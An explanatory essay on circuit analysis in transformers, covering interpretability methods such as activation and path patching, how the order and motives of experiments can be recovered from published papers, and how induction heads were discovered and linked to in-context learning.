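# Landmark Circuit Analyses as Chains of Experiments: Which Steps Depended on Earlier Results

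## What is a circuit analysis, and which experiments is it made of?

Circuit analysis is a way of finding out how a trained neural network produces one behaviour. It belongs to the field of mechanistic interpretability, whose work *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers pick something the network does reliably and experiment on its internal parts until they find a small set that accounts for the behaviour.

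Four such analyses of transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, shaped much of the later work. One found induction heads, components that continue a pattern that has already occurred once in the text. Another worked out how a small network does modular addition, the arithmetic of remainders, after it had "grokked", meaning that it began to answer unseen sums correctly long after memorising its training examples. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes a sentence with the correct one of two names, a task called indirect object identification. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studied how the same model completes a span of years with an end year later than the start year.

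Did researchers have to choose each experiment in these discoveries based on earlier results, or could they have listed all the experiments at the start? The papers mostly read as if each experiment led to the next, which is weak evidence that it did, because a paper has to present its experiments in some order. The answer affects how much time and labour this kind of work takes. Experiments listed in advance can all run at once, given enough machines, while a sequence has to wait for each result and may need an expert at every step.

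### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them for GPT-2), and predicts the next one. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each component reads from the stream (takes it as input), computes something, and writes to the stream (adds the result to it). At any point in the model, the stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier components have written. Most of the experiments below rely on this additivity.

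Attention heads are one of the two kinds of component that write to the residual stream. Each head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. It multiplies the residual vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. For a current position i and an earlier position j, the head takes the dot product of the query at i and the key at j. It then rescales these scores into attention weights Aᵢⱼ, which are positive and sum to one over all the positions the head can draw on. The head's output at position i is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, multiplied by a fourth matrix. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions the information comes from, while values determine what that information is. An earlier component can influence a head through its queries, keys or values, so experimenters often have to test the three separately.

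The other kind is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), the block in each layer that processes one token position at a time. An MLP can transform information already at its position but cannot bring in information from other positions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, so it has 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final residual vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another function then turns the logits into probabilities. Experimenters often measure the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer it to other measures in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. It cancels out the effect of components that raise both logits equally, and because each logit is roughly a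 sum of the components' contributions, it can detect a component that helps only a little. It can also mislead, because a change that merely damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement.

### What counts as a circuit

A model can be treated as a graph, with its components as points and the flow of information between them as arrows. A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that carries out one behaviour. Wang and colleagues test whether a proposed circuit does this by switching off everything outside it and comparing the performance of what is left with that of the whole model.

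The definition is loose. In earlier work on image networks, the points of the graph were features, meaningful directions in the model's internal vectors, whereas here they are whole heads and MLPs. Hanna and colleagues ask for a minimal subgraph, but Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest one. A circuit is also relative to a set of prompts. An explanation that fits one dataset may fail on another, so Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, define a behaviour as input-output pairs on a stated dataset. Two investigations can therefore be said to find the same circuit only if they use the same prompts, the same measure and the same level of detail.

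Researchers can also describe a mechanism without using circuits. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) discusses work from the 1990s that sorted the internal states of recurrent networks into classes and described the whole network as a finite-state machine.

### Experiments that only read the model

The simplest experiment is to look at attention patterns. The researcher runs the unmodified model on a prompt and records the attention weights Aᵢⱼ for each head. A head that always puts its weight on the preceding token, or on an earlier copy of the current token, is easy to spot. But the pattern doesn't show which information the head moves or whether the output depends on it.

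The logit lens gives part of the answer. A model normally applies its unembedding matrix only to the final residual vector. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist applied the same matrix to the vectors at intermediate layers and found that they often gave sensible guesses at the next token well before the final layer. This may be because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so directions tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer. Researchers can also apply the lens to the output of a single head or MLP to see which tokens that component promotes. The post warned that the lens shows only some of the information present, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it failed to give plausible predictions for two other families of language model, BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

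Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from many vectors recorded at the same place in the model, one for each prompt. It finds the direction along which they differ most, then the direction at right angles to the first along which they differ most, and so on. Plotting the vectors along the first two directions can reveal structure that is hard to see in the raw numbers, but the plot only suggests a mechanism. In a model that compares years, Hanna and colleagues found that PCA laid out the vectors feeding the relevant MLPs in order of the start year, but removing those directions hardly changed the model's performance.

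None of the three methods changes the model or requires a theory beforehand, so anyone could run them on every head and layer at the start of an analysis.

### Experiments that change the model

Researchers can test whether a component matters through ablation, also called knockout. They run the model on a prompt, replace the component's output with a fixed value, and measure how far the logit difference falls. The fixed value is zero in zero ablation, and the component's average output over some reference set of prompts in mean ablation.

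Replacing a head's output with zero can remove more than replacing it with an average. Suppose a head writes 10 on some prompts and 12 on others. Replacing either value with the average, 11, removes only the information in the difference between them. Replacing it with zero also removes a constant of about 11 that later components may rely on. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice, perhaps for this reason, and used averages. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which is a clue to the answer.

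Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's output with the same component's output on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts these methods for non-experts, describes the experiment as two prompts and three runs of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The first run records the model's internal values on the Louvre prompt, and the second gives its normal output on the Colosseum prompt. The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one component's output with the value from the Louvre run. If the model's output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. The second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead show where the model keeps track of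 the language.

Patching can be done in two directions. Noising puts values from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean one, to test whether a component is necessary. Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run, to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that the two can disagree. If a component C produces the right answer only when both A and B are intact, noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising finds them both. Denoising A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, denoising finds both and noising finds neither, because the other is enough. This second case occurs in real models, where some attention heads back each other up. A list of experiments drawn up in advance would have to include both directions, because the right one depends on how the components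 are connected, which is what the experiments are supposed to discover.

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, limits the replacement to chosen routes from one component to another. In ordinary patching, a changed component affects everything downstream of it. For path patching, the experimenter chooses a sender and a receiver. The first two runs record the internal values on the original and altered prompts. The third run uses the original prompt but replaces the sender's output with its output from the altered prompt, while holding all other attention heads at their original values. This gives the input the receiver would have received if only the sender had changed. The fourth run gives the receiver that input, lets everything after it respond normally, and measures the logit difference.

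Whether a route counts as direct depends on which components are being studied. Wang and colleagues were studying attention heads, so they let the MLPs between sender and receiver recompute and counted routes through those MLPs as direct. Hanna and colleagues treated MLPs as separate components and counted a route through one as indirect.

### Direct and indirect effects in an invented model

Consider a model with three components, A, B and C, whose logit difference is simply the sum of what the three write. On the clean prompt A writes 2, and on the corrupted prompt it writes 0. B writes twice whatever it receives from A. C ignores the others and writes 1 on either prompt. On the clean prompt the logit difference is 2 + 4 + 1 = 7. Now feed in A's corrupted value by different routes:

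| Run on the clean prompt | A as the output receives it | A as B receives it | B writes | C writes | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | – |
| A corrupted everywhere (activation patching) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Only the route A → output corrupted | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Only the route A → B → output corrupted | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

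Activation patching gives A a total effect of 6. Path patching splits this into a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of 4, which shows that A affects the output mainly through B. The two parts add up to the total because the output is a sum. In a real model they can differ slightly from the total because of a rescaling step before the logits, and the discrepancy is larger for measures based on probabilities. Direct and indirect effects can still be measured separately. When Hanna and colleagues corrupted only the direct route from one MLP in GPT-2 small to the output, performance fell by 14%, and when they corrupted its routes through later MLPs, it fell by 39%.

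Path patching looks even better if we change the invented model slightly, so that B is a backup that writes 2 minus whatever it receives from A. On the clean prompt, B now writes 0, and the logit difference is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. If we corrupt A everywhere, B writes 2 and the logit difference stays at 3, so activation patching shows no effect from A. If we corrupt only the direct route, the logit difference falls to 1.

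### Batteries, chains and rounds

A researcher working on the first version of this model might start at the output, find that B has the largest direct effect (4, against 2 for A and 0 for C), and then test which components feed into B. These experiments form a chain, in which each experiment after the first depends on an earlier result. A battery is a set of experiments that are all chosen before any of them runs. With three components, a battery is just as easy, since the researcher can test every connection, including A to B, and look at all the results together.

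Doctors face the same choice. A doctor who suspects a thyroid disorder can order TSH (the pituitary hormone that controls the gland) together with the thyroid hormones FT4 and FT3, or the laboratory can measure TSH first and continue only if it is abnormal. Ordering all three together takes one round, which is a group of tests that can run at the same time because none needs another's result. *Projected Impact of Predefined Reflex Testing Algorithms on Thyroid Function* (Alisik, Ates and colleagues, 2026) models a two-round scheme in which a high TSH leads to an FT4 test, a low TSH leads to FT4 and FT3 together, and a normal TSH ends testing. A European guideline cited in the paper needs up to three rounds for a patient with low TSH, because it calls for FT3 only if FT4 is normal.

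A new round begins when an experiment depends on an earlier result, regardless of when the experiments are run. A doctor who orders three tests on three different days, without looking at any result in between, has still run a single battery of tests, which counts as one round.

Running tests in a chain reduces the number of tests, but it can miss whatever the first test doesn't flag. Applied to a year of orders at one Turkish hospital, the scheme of Alisik and colleagues would have cut the number of thyroid tests from 130,413 to 69,339, mostly because about 90% of the TSH results were normal. In *Evaluation of Thyroid Hormone Status*, Stedman, Taylor and colleagues (2025) looked at people in Greater Manchester who were not on thyroid medication and had had TSH and FT4 tested at the same time. Of 3,992 low FT4 results, 3,319 came with a normal TSH, so a TSH-first chain would have missed 83%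 of them. These missed cases were under 1% of all the normal TSH results in the study, and whether they justify the extra tests is a medical question. Circuit analysis involves the same trade-off, because a component that shows no effect in the first sweep may never be tested again.

The number of possible tests limits what a battery can cover. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts about 32,000 connections between components in GPT-2 small, and testing each of them once is slow but feasible. Testing every complete route from input to output is not. In each layer, a route can go through any of the 12 heads or bypass them, and then go through the MLP or bypass it, which makes 26 options. Over 12 layers that comes to 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion routes, even before separating queries, keys and values. Researchers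 studying long routes therefore have to use earlier results or a prior guess to decide which ones to test.

Practitioners are usually advised to run their experiments as a chain. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patching, moving to finer components and using path patching last. They also distinguish exploratory patching, which sweeps over components one at a time to find which are involved, from confirmatory patching, which tests a proposed circuit as a whole. A sweep over all 144 heads doesn't depend on any earlier result, so researchers can specify it in advance. They can also choose the form of the confirmatory test in advance, but they can't run it until they have a circuit to test.

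Not every chain of tests needs an expert's judgement along the way. *Laboratory Demand Management Strategies* (Mrazek, Haschke-Becher and colleagues, 2021) compares two kinds of sequential testing in laboratory medicine. In reflex testing, a computer adds the next test by a fixed algorithm, as in the thyroid scheme. In reflective testing, a specialist interprets the results together with what is known about the patient before deciding what to add.

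Conmy and colleagues divide the usual circuit-analysis workflow into three steps: choose a behaviour with prompts and a measure, choose the graph's level of detail, and then patch repeatedly to remove whatever is unnecessary. Their algorithm ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), still used in work such as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), carries out the third step. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its value on a corrupted prompt. If the model's predictions shift by less than a preset threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently; otherwise the connection stays. Each removal changes the graph on which the next test runs, so the procedure is sequential, and on one task the order of the tests affected the result. No person makes a decision between the first test and the last, but people still have to choose the behaviour,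 prompts, level of detail and threshold beforehand, and work out afterwards what the surviving components do.

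## How can the order and the reasons of experiments be recovered from published work?

To tell whether an experiment depended on an earlier result, a reader needs to know the order of the experiments and why the researchers ran the later one. Published papers are an unreliable guide to both. The immunologist Peter Medawar, in his BBC talk *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), argued that papers misrepresent the thinking behind the work even when every fact in them is correct. Researchers usually write the results section as if they had no idea what they would find, and the discussion as if they were asking for the first time what the data mean. Medawar held that all experimental work starts from an expectation, and that researchers choose experiments and judge which observations are relevant based on it. Without a record of that expectation, a reader can't tell which results were surprises.

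Circuit papers fit this description only partly. Wang and colleagues describe their work as a series of steps and state a hypothesis before many of their tests, which supplies some of the reasons Medawar found missing. But authors can also tidy up a step-by-step account. *Scientific experimental articles are modernist stories* (Kozlov and Stuart, 2024) reviews a long tradition in the philosophy of science that treats published reasoning as a reconstruction. Authors change the order of events and give cleaner motives than they had, and some introductions contain a "semi-fictional" reason for asking the question that the results turned out to answer. Kozlov and Stuart are fairly forgiving about this, since researchers often learn which question they have answered only after they see the results.

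Working scientists describe the same habit. In *Is the scientific paper still a fraud?*, Tregoning (2026) writes that the data in a paper's first figure often come from the last experiment. Some authors do this on principle. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* quotes the psychologist Daryl Bem's advice that an article should be "a short story with a single linear narrative line".

In 2025, Neel Nanda, a mechanistic interpretability researcher who has supervised more than 20 papers, described the research that comes before writing a paper. He divides the work after choosing a problem into exploration, understanding and distillation. During exploration, researchers often don't know which questions to ask, so they run many quick experiments and follow up whatever looks interesting. Understanding begins when they have specific hypotheses and know what evidence would count for or against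 them. In distillation, they reduce the findings to a few claims and assemble the checks and baselines that a sceptical reader would want. They may return to exploration at any point if they get a strange result.

A paper is the product of distillation, so it probably omits much of the exploration. Some of its experiments, such as baseline comparisons, may date from the last weeks of the project without depending on any earlier result. Nanda also thinks that research needs repeated rounds of feedback that can't run in parallel, because researchers start projects confused. This is an experienced supervisor's judgement about research in general, and it doesn't show which experiments in a particular paper had to wait for earlier results.

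### What each kind of evidence can show

Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, name three obstacles to reconstructing how a project developed. Papers rarely give the order of the intermediate steps, only the researchers know their reasons, and people have limited access to their own past reasoning. Code versions, experiment logs and publication dates can confirm the order, but no similar evidence can confirm the reasons, so when Li and Chen reconstructed eight machine-learning projects, they relied on what the researchers had written or told them about their reasons.

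An experiment's content is often better evidence of what preceded it than its position in the paper. If researchers patch the queries of one particular head in GPT-2 small, they must have had an earlier result that led them to it, because nothing distinguishes it beforehand from the other 143 heads. It may be unclear which result that was, since they could have noticed the head in an attention plot and run the sweep over all the heads later, for the paper.

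Authors' wording can help establish both the order of experiments and the reasons for them. Wang and colleagues write that "in initial investigations" they knocked out MLPs one at a time, which places those tests early. They also describe knocking out a whole group of heads and write, "To our surprise, the circuit still worked", before reporting a search for the heads that had taken over. This is about the best evidence a published paper can give, because it reports the failed expectation together with the experiment that followed. The word "surprising" alone is weaker evidence, because authors also use it for results that they think will surprise the reader or that led to no further experiment.

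Appendices often hold experiments that would have interrupted the main story, but they seldom show when the team ran them. Limitations sections can also mention experiments that a team never ran. For example, Wang and colleagues list several checks that they skipped for lack of time.

Informal companion posts to a paper can reveal changes of plan that the paper leaves out. In their paper, Wang and colleagues give a sound reason for ablating heads using averages over sentences with three unrelated names. Only their companion post shows that this choice corrected an earlier one. They had first averaged over the original sentences, and ablating two important classes of head then seemed to do little.

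Interviews are useful mainly for learning about a researcher's general habits. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda says he sometimes tries to confirm a hypothesis, sometimes tries to break it, and sometimes just gathers information about a system that confuses him. To learn why a researcher ran a particular experiment, an interviewer would have to ask about it, and the researcher would answer already knowing how the project ended.

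If a team developed its code in public, the code history shows when the script for each experiment first appeared. These dates suggest the order in which the team wrote the scripts, but not the reasons for that order. If the team uploaded all its code at publication, the history doesn't show the order.

Differences between versions of a paper can show what changed and roughly when. Li and Chen compare two versions of a paper on MLR-Copilot, a system that automates machine-learning research. The 2024 version prompted an existing language model for ideas, while the 2025 version used a model trained to produce them. The authors explained that they made the change because a better method of generating ideas had become available.

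When these sources disagree, a dated record is better evidence of the order of experiments than anyone's memory. The only evidence of the reasons is what the researchers said about them, and an account written during the work deserves more weight than one written years later.

### Four classes of experiment

In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) ask a similar question about published statistical analyses: would the researchers have run a different test if their data had come out differently? They write a test whose choices are fixed in advance as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is all the choices about how to analyse it, such as whom to exclude and which groups to compare. If those choices depend on the data, the test is T(y; φ(y)), even if the researchers only ever run one test. Gelman and Loken argue that researchers easily do this without noticing, because each choice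 looks reasonable given the data. Their concern was false positives, but the same question can separate experiments that could all have run at once from those that had to wait for earlier results.

For an invented example, suppose a team studies how a language model with 144 heads completes "The opposite of hot is" with "cold", using a few hundred word pairs of this kind. Its experiments could fall into four classes:

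| Class | Decision rule | Experiment in the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | The team could have written it down in full, with its components, prompts and measure, before seeing any result on the model. | Ablate each of the 144 heads in turn and measure the logit difference between the opposite and a synonym. |
| Targeted | The team knew the kind of experiment in advance, but an earlier result picked the target. | One head has by far the largest effect, so the team uses path patching to find which earlier heads influence its queries. |
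| Hypothesis test | An earlier, unsurprising result suggested an explanation, and the team designed the experiment to check it. | The head attends to the word "opposite", so the team suspects that it carries the instruction to reverse the meaning. They replace its output with its output on "A synonym of hot is" and predict "warm". |
| Surprise-prompted | An earlier result contradicted what the team expected, and nobody would have run the experiment if that result had come out as expected. | The replacement works for rare words, but the model still answers "cold" for "hot". The team sorts the word pairs by how often they occur together in ordinary text and repeats the replacement on each group. |

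The last three classes are the result-dependent experiments. The first question in classifying an experiment is whether the team could have planned it. If not, the next question is whether they would have run it without a surprise. If they would have, it is a hypothesis test when they designed it to check a particular explanation, and a targeted experiment when they applied a standard method to a newly identified target.

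An experiment is "planned" if the researchers could have specified it in full with what they knew at the start, whether or not they wrote a plan. We require the full specification because almost any step looks foreseeable in hindsight, which makes it easy to count too many steps as planned. A plan to "examine whichever head matters most" doesn't specify the head, and only a result can identify it, so the later examination of that head is targeted.

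*Scientific experiments beyond surprise and beauty* (Kozlov, 2023) discusses several philosophers' accounts of surprise in science, which centre on a conflict between a result and what the researcher already believed. A striking pattern found in a sweep run out of curiosity contradicts no earlier belief, so it is not a surprise in this sense, and the experiments that follow it are targeted experiments or hypothesis tests.

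If the replacement in the invented study had produced a synonym for every word, the team would have had its confirmation and no reason to sort the pairs by frequency. The sorting was therefore surprise-prompted. It would be planned if the team sorted its word pairs by frequency in every project, however odd the result of the sorting.

A planned experiment can therefore produce the surprise. Schneider (2025), in *The controls that got out of control*, gives an example from Thomas Cech's laboratory, which was studying how cells cut unneeded stretches out of RNA. The team ran a planned control without the cell extract that was supposed to do the cutting, and the RNA was cut anyway. They then made the RNA outside cells to rule out a protein clinging to it, and it was still cut. This second experiment was surprise-prompted, because the team would have had no reason to look for a stray protein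 if the control had come out as expected.

### Hard cases

The number of experiments in a paper depends on how one divides the work. Ablating 144 heads takes 144 tests, but they count as one experiment if the researchers chose them together to answer one question. Repeating the experiment on more prompts to check that the result is stable doesn't add to the count, but repeating it with some heads switched off, because an earlier result suggested doing so, does. Other readers could reasonably divide the work more finely, which would change the totals more than the dependencies between experiments.

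One surprise can lead to several experiments. If the team in the invented study then looked for the component that links "hot" and "cold", that search would also be surprise-prompted, provided that nobody would have looked without the odd result. Surprises therefore have to be counted separately from the experiments they prompted.

Sometimes an experiment follows from a surprising result that other researchers published. In 1995 Su Guo and Kenneth Kemphues tried to silence a gene in worms by injecting RNA complementary to the gene's messenger RNA. As a control they injected RNA with the same sequence as the messenger RNA, which should have had no effect, but it silenced the gene equally well. They published the result without being able to explain it. Three years later, as Schneider recounts, the groups of Andrew Fire and Craig Mello showed that the two kinds of RNA paired together were more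 than 100 times as effective as either alone. Fire and Mello's groups could have planned that comparison before they had any results of their own, so it counts as planned within their project, with a note that it followed from an earlier surprise. The note matters because a list of experiments drawn up before the earlier work appeared could not have included the comparison. The same rule applies when a circuit analysis builds on published findings, including findings about the same model.

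Surprises that authors don't mention are harder to handle, and they may be common. According to Times Higher Education, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded scientists' conversations in university laboratories and found that more than half the experiments they discussed had given unexpected results. In *Questionable research practices in ecology and evolution*, Fraser, Parker and colleagues (2018) surveyed 807 researchers, and 51% said they had at least once reported an unexpected finding as though they had predicted it.

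*Evidence of HARKing in mouse behavioural tests of anxiety* (Rosso, Herrera and colleagues, 2024) found signs of the practice in published papers. It examined 206 studies that gave mice diazepam, a drug that can reduce anxiety or sedate. Among papers that stated a prediction, 42 of the 46 cases where the mice became more active described the drug as a standard treatment for anxiety, while 35 of the 42 cases where activity fell described it as a standard sedative. None of the 206 papers described its result as contrary to expectation. These rates come from other fields and may not carry over to interpretability, but they show that a paper's failure to mention surprise is poor evidence that the result was expected.

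An experiment counts as surprise-prompted only if the paper or another record shows that a result went against the team's expectation. Guessing at unrecorded surprises would be unreliable, because a reader who looks for them is likely to find some that never happened. Where a surprise seems likely but nobody recorded one, the experiment keeps whichever other class fits, with a note of the doubt. The count of surprise-prompted experiments is therefore a minimum.

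Most abandoned experiments go unreported. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) calls this part of a "Storytelling Tax", because a project that branched and hit dead ends is written up as a linear sequence. However, as Li and Chen note, the report on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, describes two approaches that its developers gave up and explains why. *Reflections on Traceability for Visualization Research* (2026) presents a tool for recording abandoned directions. Its authors used the tool to document their own failed attempt to find starting points in their project notes with off-the-shelf language software.

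An abandoned experiment counts only if a public record describes both what the researchers did and why. The effect of leaving out the rest is hard to predict. Routine sweeps that found nothing are easy to leave out of a paper, and omitting them makes the work look more dependent on earlier results than it was. Omitting an abandoned line of work also omits the surprising result that ended it, which makes the work look less dependent.

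## How were induction heads found and tied to in-context learning?

Researchers at Anthropic found induction heads in very small transformers, and Elhage and colleagues published the mechanism in December 2021. Three months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these heads may be responsible for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict later tokens better by using earlier ones. Both papers state who did what, and these statements are the best public evidence of the order of the work.

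### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and later A appears again: [A][B] … [A]. An induction head raises the logit of B as the next token. The name "Dursley", for example, can reach a model as the three tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" (A) appears for the second time, an induction head raises the logit of "ley" (B). This takes two heads in different layers:

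1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head puts most of its attention weight on the token just before the current one. At B, it copies the identity of A into the residual stream. The stream there now holds two facts: this token is B, and the token before it was A.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second A. Its key at B comes from what the previous-token head wrote, so that key also represents A. The query and the key match, and the head attends to B, meaning that it puts most of its attention weight there.
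3. The induction head copies the identity of B to the current position, which raises B's logit.

One ordinary attention layer can't do this. A head in the first layer scores a pair of positions using only the two tokens and their positions, so its score for B is the same whatever token comes before B. Attending a fixed distance back doesn't help either, because the gap between the two copies of A varies. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that B and the second A share no information until an earlier layer moves some.

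Models can produce the same behaviour in another way. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that in GPT-2 an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of A and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the token just after that position.

### Zero, one and two layers

Elhage and colleagues removed the MLPs from their models and started with the smallest case, a model with no layers. This model represents the current token as a vector t, with a 1 for that token and 0 for every other. It multiplies t by an embedding matrix E and then by an unembedding matrix U, so the logits are UEt. It can learn only which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

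For a model with one attention layer, they multiplied out the whole computation into a sum over routes from input to output, a step they call path expansion. The logits at position i become

UEtᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (UOₕE) tⱼ

where Oₕ is the product of head h's value and output matrices. The first term is the zero-layer model again. Each of the others gives the effect on every possible next token when head h attends to token tⱼ. The attention weights come from the scores tᵢᵀ(EᵀMₕE)tⱼ, where Mₕ combines the head's query and key matrices. The two matrices in brackets are tables with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, so researchers can read them without running the model on any text.

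The largest entries mostly showed copying, meaning that when a head attended to a token, it raised that token's own logit. To measure this, Elhage and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of UOₕE. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were copying. They treat the measure as strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

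In a two-layer model, second-layer heads can also use what first-layer heads have written. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and measured it for every pair of heads, separately for queries, keys and values. For keys, the measure is

‖M₂O₁‖ / (‖M₂‖ ‖O₁‖)

minus its typical value for random matrices, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. With 12 heads per layer and three kinds of composition, this gives 432 numbers, all computed from the weights. Only one kind stood out: some second-layer heads built their keys from the output of a single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token.

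On the opening of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, these second-layer heads often attended to an earlier copy of the token that came next. This suggested induction, so the team tested the heads on random tokens repeated three times. The heads still found the right token, which they could do only by using the repetition, since knowing which words usually go together doesn't help on a random sequence.

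The team then checked the weights. If the proposed mechanism is right, UO₂E should copy tokens and EᵀM₂O₁E should match each token with itself, so both matrices should have mostly positive eigenvalues. They did for all the induction heads. Finally, the team tested routes through the values of two heads in a row, which looked negligible one by one but might have mattered in total. Removing them all at once hardly changed the loss.

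A later correction to the paper reported a bug in the code behind the composition diagram. The faulty measure responded strongly to the link between an induction head and a previous-token head but filtered out other kinds of composition. The corrected diagram still shows that link, but two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues had asked whether their eigenvalue check was circular, since they had picked the heads for their strong key composition and then examined that same composition. They answered that strong composition need not have positive eigenvalues. The bug weakens this answer a little, because the faulty measure already favoured heads that work like induction heads. It doesn't affect the evidence from the heads' behaviour on random tokens.

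The team may not have found the heads in this order. According to the contribution statement, Chris Olah discovered them, and the analysis of the small models drew heavily on earlier experiments. The statement doesn't describe how he noticed the heads. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both papers, said on the podcast AXRP that he joined Anthropic after the discovery and can't speak to its history, but he guessed that the heads were easy to spot. If tokens 0 to 30 of a text repeat as tokens 100 to 130, an induction head attends 99 places back from each repeated token, which makes a diagonal stripe in a plot of its attention pattern. Olah may therefore have seen the stripe before anyone measured composition. Plotting attention patterns and measuring composition can each be done for every head without any earlier result, so the team could have first found the heads in a planned sweep.

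### The bump in the training loss

A model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. During training, the average loss usually falls more and more slowly. According to the contribution statement in Olsson and colleagues, Olah noticed a bump in the loss curve of a two-layer model. He then had the idea of looking at which tokens' losses changed most over the bump, and made the connection to in-context learning. The paper presents its first argument in almost the reverse order, starting with in-context learning, then moving to induction heads and the bump, and ending with individual tokens, so a reader without the contribution statement would probably get the order of discovery wrong.

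After the bump, a small model's predictions of individual tokens changed in ways that an induction head would cause, which is good evidence for induction. The model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times in the passage. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

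Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning during training as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. The difference is negative when the model predicts better later in the text. Its size was below 0.15 before the bump and about 0.4 after it. A size of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5, as a geometric average). The change happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training and did not occur in one-layer models.

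They also needed a way to recognise induction heads in models too complicated to analyse through their weights, so they defined these heads by two properties on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token (prefix matching), and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). When they applied this test to copies of each model saved at different points in training, they found that induction heads formed in the same window as the jump in in-context learning. The study of GPT-2 small later used the same test.

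The study covered 34 models, including small ones with one to six layers, with and without MLPs, and six larger ones with up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. PCA on the models' losses on 10,000 tokens also showed their training trajectories turning sharply in that window.

Induction heads formed as in-context learning improved, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused the improvement. Most of these models saw the same data in the same order, which could explain the shared timing, although small models trained on a different dataset behaved the same way. Olsson and colleagues also ruled out scheduled changes in the training settings as the cause. They took most seriously the possibility that other kinds of composition between heads might form at the same time and account for part of the improvement in larger models. Muşat and colleagues later tested cause and effect in a simplified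 two-layer model. They let training adjust only three numbers, one for each step of the induction mechanism, and the loss fell in much the same way as when the whole model could change.

After the bump, the score was nearly the same at every model size, although Olsson and colleagues write that one might expect larger models to be better at in-context learning. They therefore compared the losses of large and small models position by position. The large models predicted better everywhere, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so the score, which is the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500, hardly reflected it.

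### Changing the models

If induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning, making them easier to form should make it happen sooner. Olsson and colleagues changed each head's keys to

kⱼ ← σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

where α is a number that each head learns and σ turns it into a fraction between 0 and 1. These "smeared" keys mix in the key of the previous token. The key at B can then represent A without any help from an earlier layer, so even a one-layer model can do induction.

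They trained one- and two-layer models with this change. The one-layer models now developed in-context learning, and the two-layer models developed it earlier than before. Nanda told AXRP that the smeared models had no bump at all, but the paper is the better record. This shows that matching on the previous token is enough to produce the improvement in small models, though larger models could also rely on something else.

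The team also ran more than 50,000 ablations on the small models, removing one head at a time at many points in training. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. The team considered the evidence only suggestive for small models with MLPs. They ran no ablations on the large models, where a full set would have taken a lot of compute. They also compared each ablation's effect on 10,000 tokens with the change across the bump, and found that removing induction heads partly undid that change.

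The main version of these ablations kept the attention patterns of later heads fixed. A previous-token head helps induction by changing where a later head attends, so this version can't detect that contribution. The paper's appendix gives the results of removing heads completely.

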